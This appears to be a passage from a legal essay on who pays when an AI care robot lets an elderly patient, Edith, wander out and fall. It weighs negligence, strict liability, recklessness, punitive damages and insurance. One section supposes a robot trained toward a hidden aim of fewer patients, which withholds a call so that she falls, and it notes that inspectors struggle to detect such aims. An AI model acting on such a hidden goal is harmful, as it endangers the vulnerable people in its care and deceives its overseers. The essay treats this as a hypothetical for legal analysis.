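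These arguments are good for general-purpose models but weaker for Edith's robot. The maker sold the robot, so product liability can apply, and most of the robot's benefits go to patients and families who pay for care. Strict liability for defects seems the better rule here, partly because an 84-year-old would not have to argue about what engineers ought to have known.

Ramakrishnan accepts that carelessness is hard to prove and proposes a remedy within negligence. When a model clearly malfunctions, a jury could find the developer careless from the malfunction alone, without expert evidence. Edith's robot followed its program, so it didn't malfunction in the engineer's sense. But Ramakrishnan would also count behaviour that clearly violates legitimate expectations of safety as a malfunction. The robot said nothing to anyone while a confused woman walked out onto ice, which might qualify.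 With this remedy, negligence would give Edith much of what strict liability gives her.

### What the night manager knew

Criminal law treats people more harshly if they knew about the danger. Under the Model Penal Code, a person is reckless if they consciously ignore a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and ignoring it is a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave.

Suppose the care company's night manager had read a report that its robots had let several patients wander out that winter without calling anybody, and that she understood the danger but kept the setting to save on nurses' fees. A prosecutor would have a reasonable case that she was reckless. If she hadn't read the report, she may have been negligent but was probably not reckless, unless she avoided opening it because she suspected what it contained. The engineer who taught the robot not to lie was not reckless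 for that choice alone.

Her lawyer would argue that 2 per cent is not a substantial risk, and for one outing a jury might agree. But if the robots let patients out a hundred times in a winter, the chance of at least one bad fall is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. The manager could have expected an injury, although she couldn't have known it would be Edith's. This doesn't mean she intended it. The builder of a long tunnel may be almost sure that some worker will get hurt, but nobody says he intends the injury.

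Ayres and Balkin's approach would be too harsh here. They propose that where the law requires recklessness, knowledge or purpose from a human, courts should judge the use of AI programs by whether the people behind them acted reasonably. Under that standard, a criminal court could convict a manager who had never noticed the danger. They explain that the law considers people's mental states to protect human liberty and avoid discouraging innocent activity. They rightly say that a program has no such liberty to protect, but the manager does, and she might go to prison. Their two worked examples, defamation and copyright, mostly concern payment, for which an objective standard is easier to justify.

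A law that punishes people for knowing about a risk can also encourage them not to look for it. Ramakrishnan similarly worries that civil liability may discourage AI developers from investigating and disclosing risks that only they can discover, and therefore wants regulators or independent experts to check developers' work before anyone gets hurt. For care robots, a simple version would be a duty to report every patient who leaves unattended.

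### The same evening with a malicious robot

Now suppose the robot in Edith's flat wants her to fall. Its training has given it the aim of having fewer patients to look after, and it would not have to look after Edith if she were in hospital. It refuses to make the false promise because the promise might keep her safe. It gives the same warning in the same tone, expecting her to ignore it, and calls nobody. Edith goes out, slips and breaks her hip.

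The nurse would still have cost 300 euros, the risk was still 2 per cent, the loss is still 50,000 euros, and the same alternative design would have prevented the fall. Edith should therefore receive the same compensation from the same companies.

A record of the robot's malice could still be strong evidence of a defect, because a patient is entitled to expect that her care robot does not aim to injure her. Under the European directive, once the defect was proved, the court would presume that it caused the injury if the injury was of a kind typically consistent with the defect, as an injury from a fall would be. The maker might try to rebut this by showing that a well-meaning robot with the same settings would also have let Edith go. Edith could then rely on the missing call, which is a defect in both robots.

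Malice also affects what the maker should have foreseen. Although the malicious robot was no more dangerous than the well-meaning one that evening, a robot that wants patients to fall may find more effective ways to cause falls than keeping quiet. If the maker had discovered this aim in testing, it should have expected worse accidents later. If the chance of a bad fall on some later evening were 10 per cent, the expected loss would be 5,000 euros, enough to justify paying a person to watch all night. The more obvious precaution, however, would be not to sell the robot.

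Well-hidden malice might help the maker avoid liability. Under the directive, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. Inspectors still find it very hard to identify a trained model's aims, so this defence might succeed if the malice were the only defect. It would fail for the missing call, which anyone could have discovered by opening the front door during a test.

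In the United States, malice might also lead to punitive damages, which courts add to compensation when a defendant behaved outrageously. The defendant is the company, so the award depends on the company's own state of mind. If its managers knew about the robot's malice and sold it anyway, a jury could award punitive damages against the company. If nobody at the company knew and nobody ignored warning signs, the robot's malice alone is a poor reason to award them. German courts don't award punitive damages.

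In one kind of case, the robot's intentions might determine whether Edith gets any compensation. Suppose she doesn't fall but wanders terrified for an hour until a neighbour brings her home. American negligence law compensates people for purely emotional or financial harm only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan calls the resulting lack of a remedy for some harms caused by AI a "remedial black-hole problem" and proposes a new duty for developers. They would have to take reasonable care not to release artificial agents that do things that would be intentional wrongs or crimes if the agents were legal persons.

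To apply that duty, a court would often have to ask what the robot was trying to do. A carer who lets a confused patient leave, hoping she comes to harm, may well be committing an intentional wrong, while one who honestly tries to dissuade her isn't. So Edith might win only against the maker of the malicious robot, even though she suffered the same hour of terror in both cases. Ramakrishnan also suggests basing the duty on people's clear expectations of safety, which would avoid this difference.

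### Should a maker pay if it did nothing wrong?

The maker in Edith's case could have done better. Suppose instead that it had programmed the robot to call a nurse whenever a patient opened the door at night, and had tested this thoroughly. The robot tries to call, but a chip fails because of a tiny flaw that no reasonable inspection would have caught, and Edith falls. The robot was defective, so under the directive the maker owes her compensation. The defence about scientific knowledge probably won't protect the maker, since engineers know that chips sometimes have such flaws.

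This can seem unfair. The maker took every reasonable precaution, and on Kant's view the bad results of doing one's duty can't be imputed to the person who did it. The cost to the maker also raises the price of robots, and some families who can't afford them may end up with no night care at all. If society thinks Edith deserves help, everyone could contribute. Ramakrishnan cites Jin Yoshikawa's proposal for universal social insurance that would replace most lawsuits over injuries caused by AI.

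But Edith did nothing wrong either, and if the maker doesn't pay, she may have to bear a loss of 50,000 euros. The maker chose to sell robots for profit, knowing a few would fail, and it can spread the cost. With 10,000 robots in use and four such accidents a year, the bill is 200,000 euros a year, or 20 euros per robot. Most patients would presumably accept that price in advance, since none of them knows who will fall. The law can also make the maker pay without blaming it. A man who accidentally breaks a vase in a friend's house may offer to replace it without thinking he was careless.

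Ramakrishnan thinks the law and ordinary moral thought are both deeply divided about when liability should depend on fault. The argument for paying seems stronger for a maker with 10,000 robots than for a workshop that has sold thirty, because a single accident would cost the workshop more than 1,600 euros per robot and could close it down. Insurance would solve most of this problem by pooling the workshop's risk with that of larger makers. The directive offers some relief to small companies that write software for other firms' robots. If such a company's program is defective, the robot's maker still has to pay Edith in full, but it can agree by contract not to recover the money from the small company.
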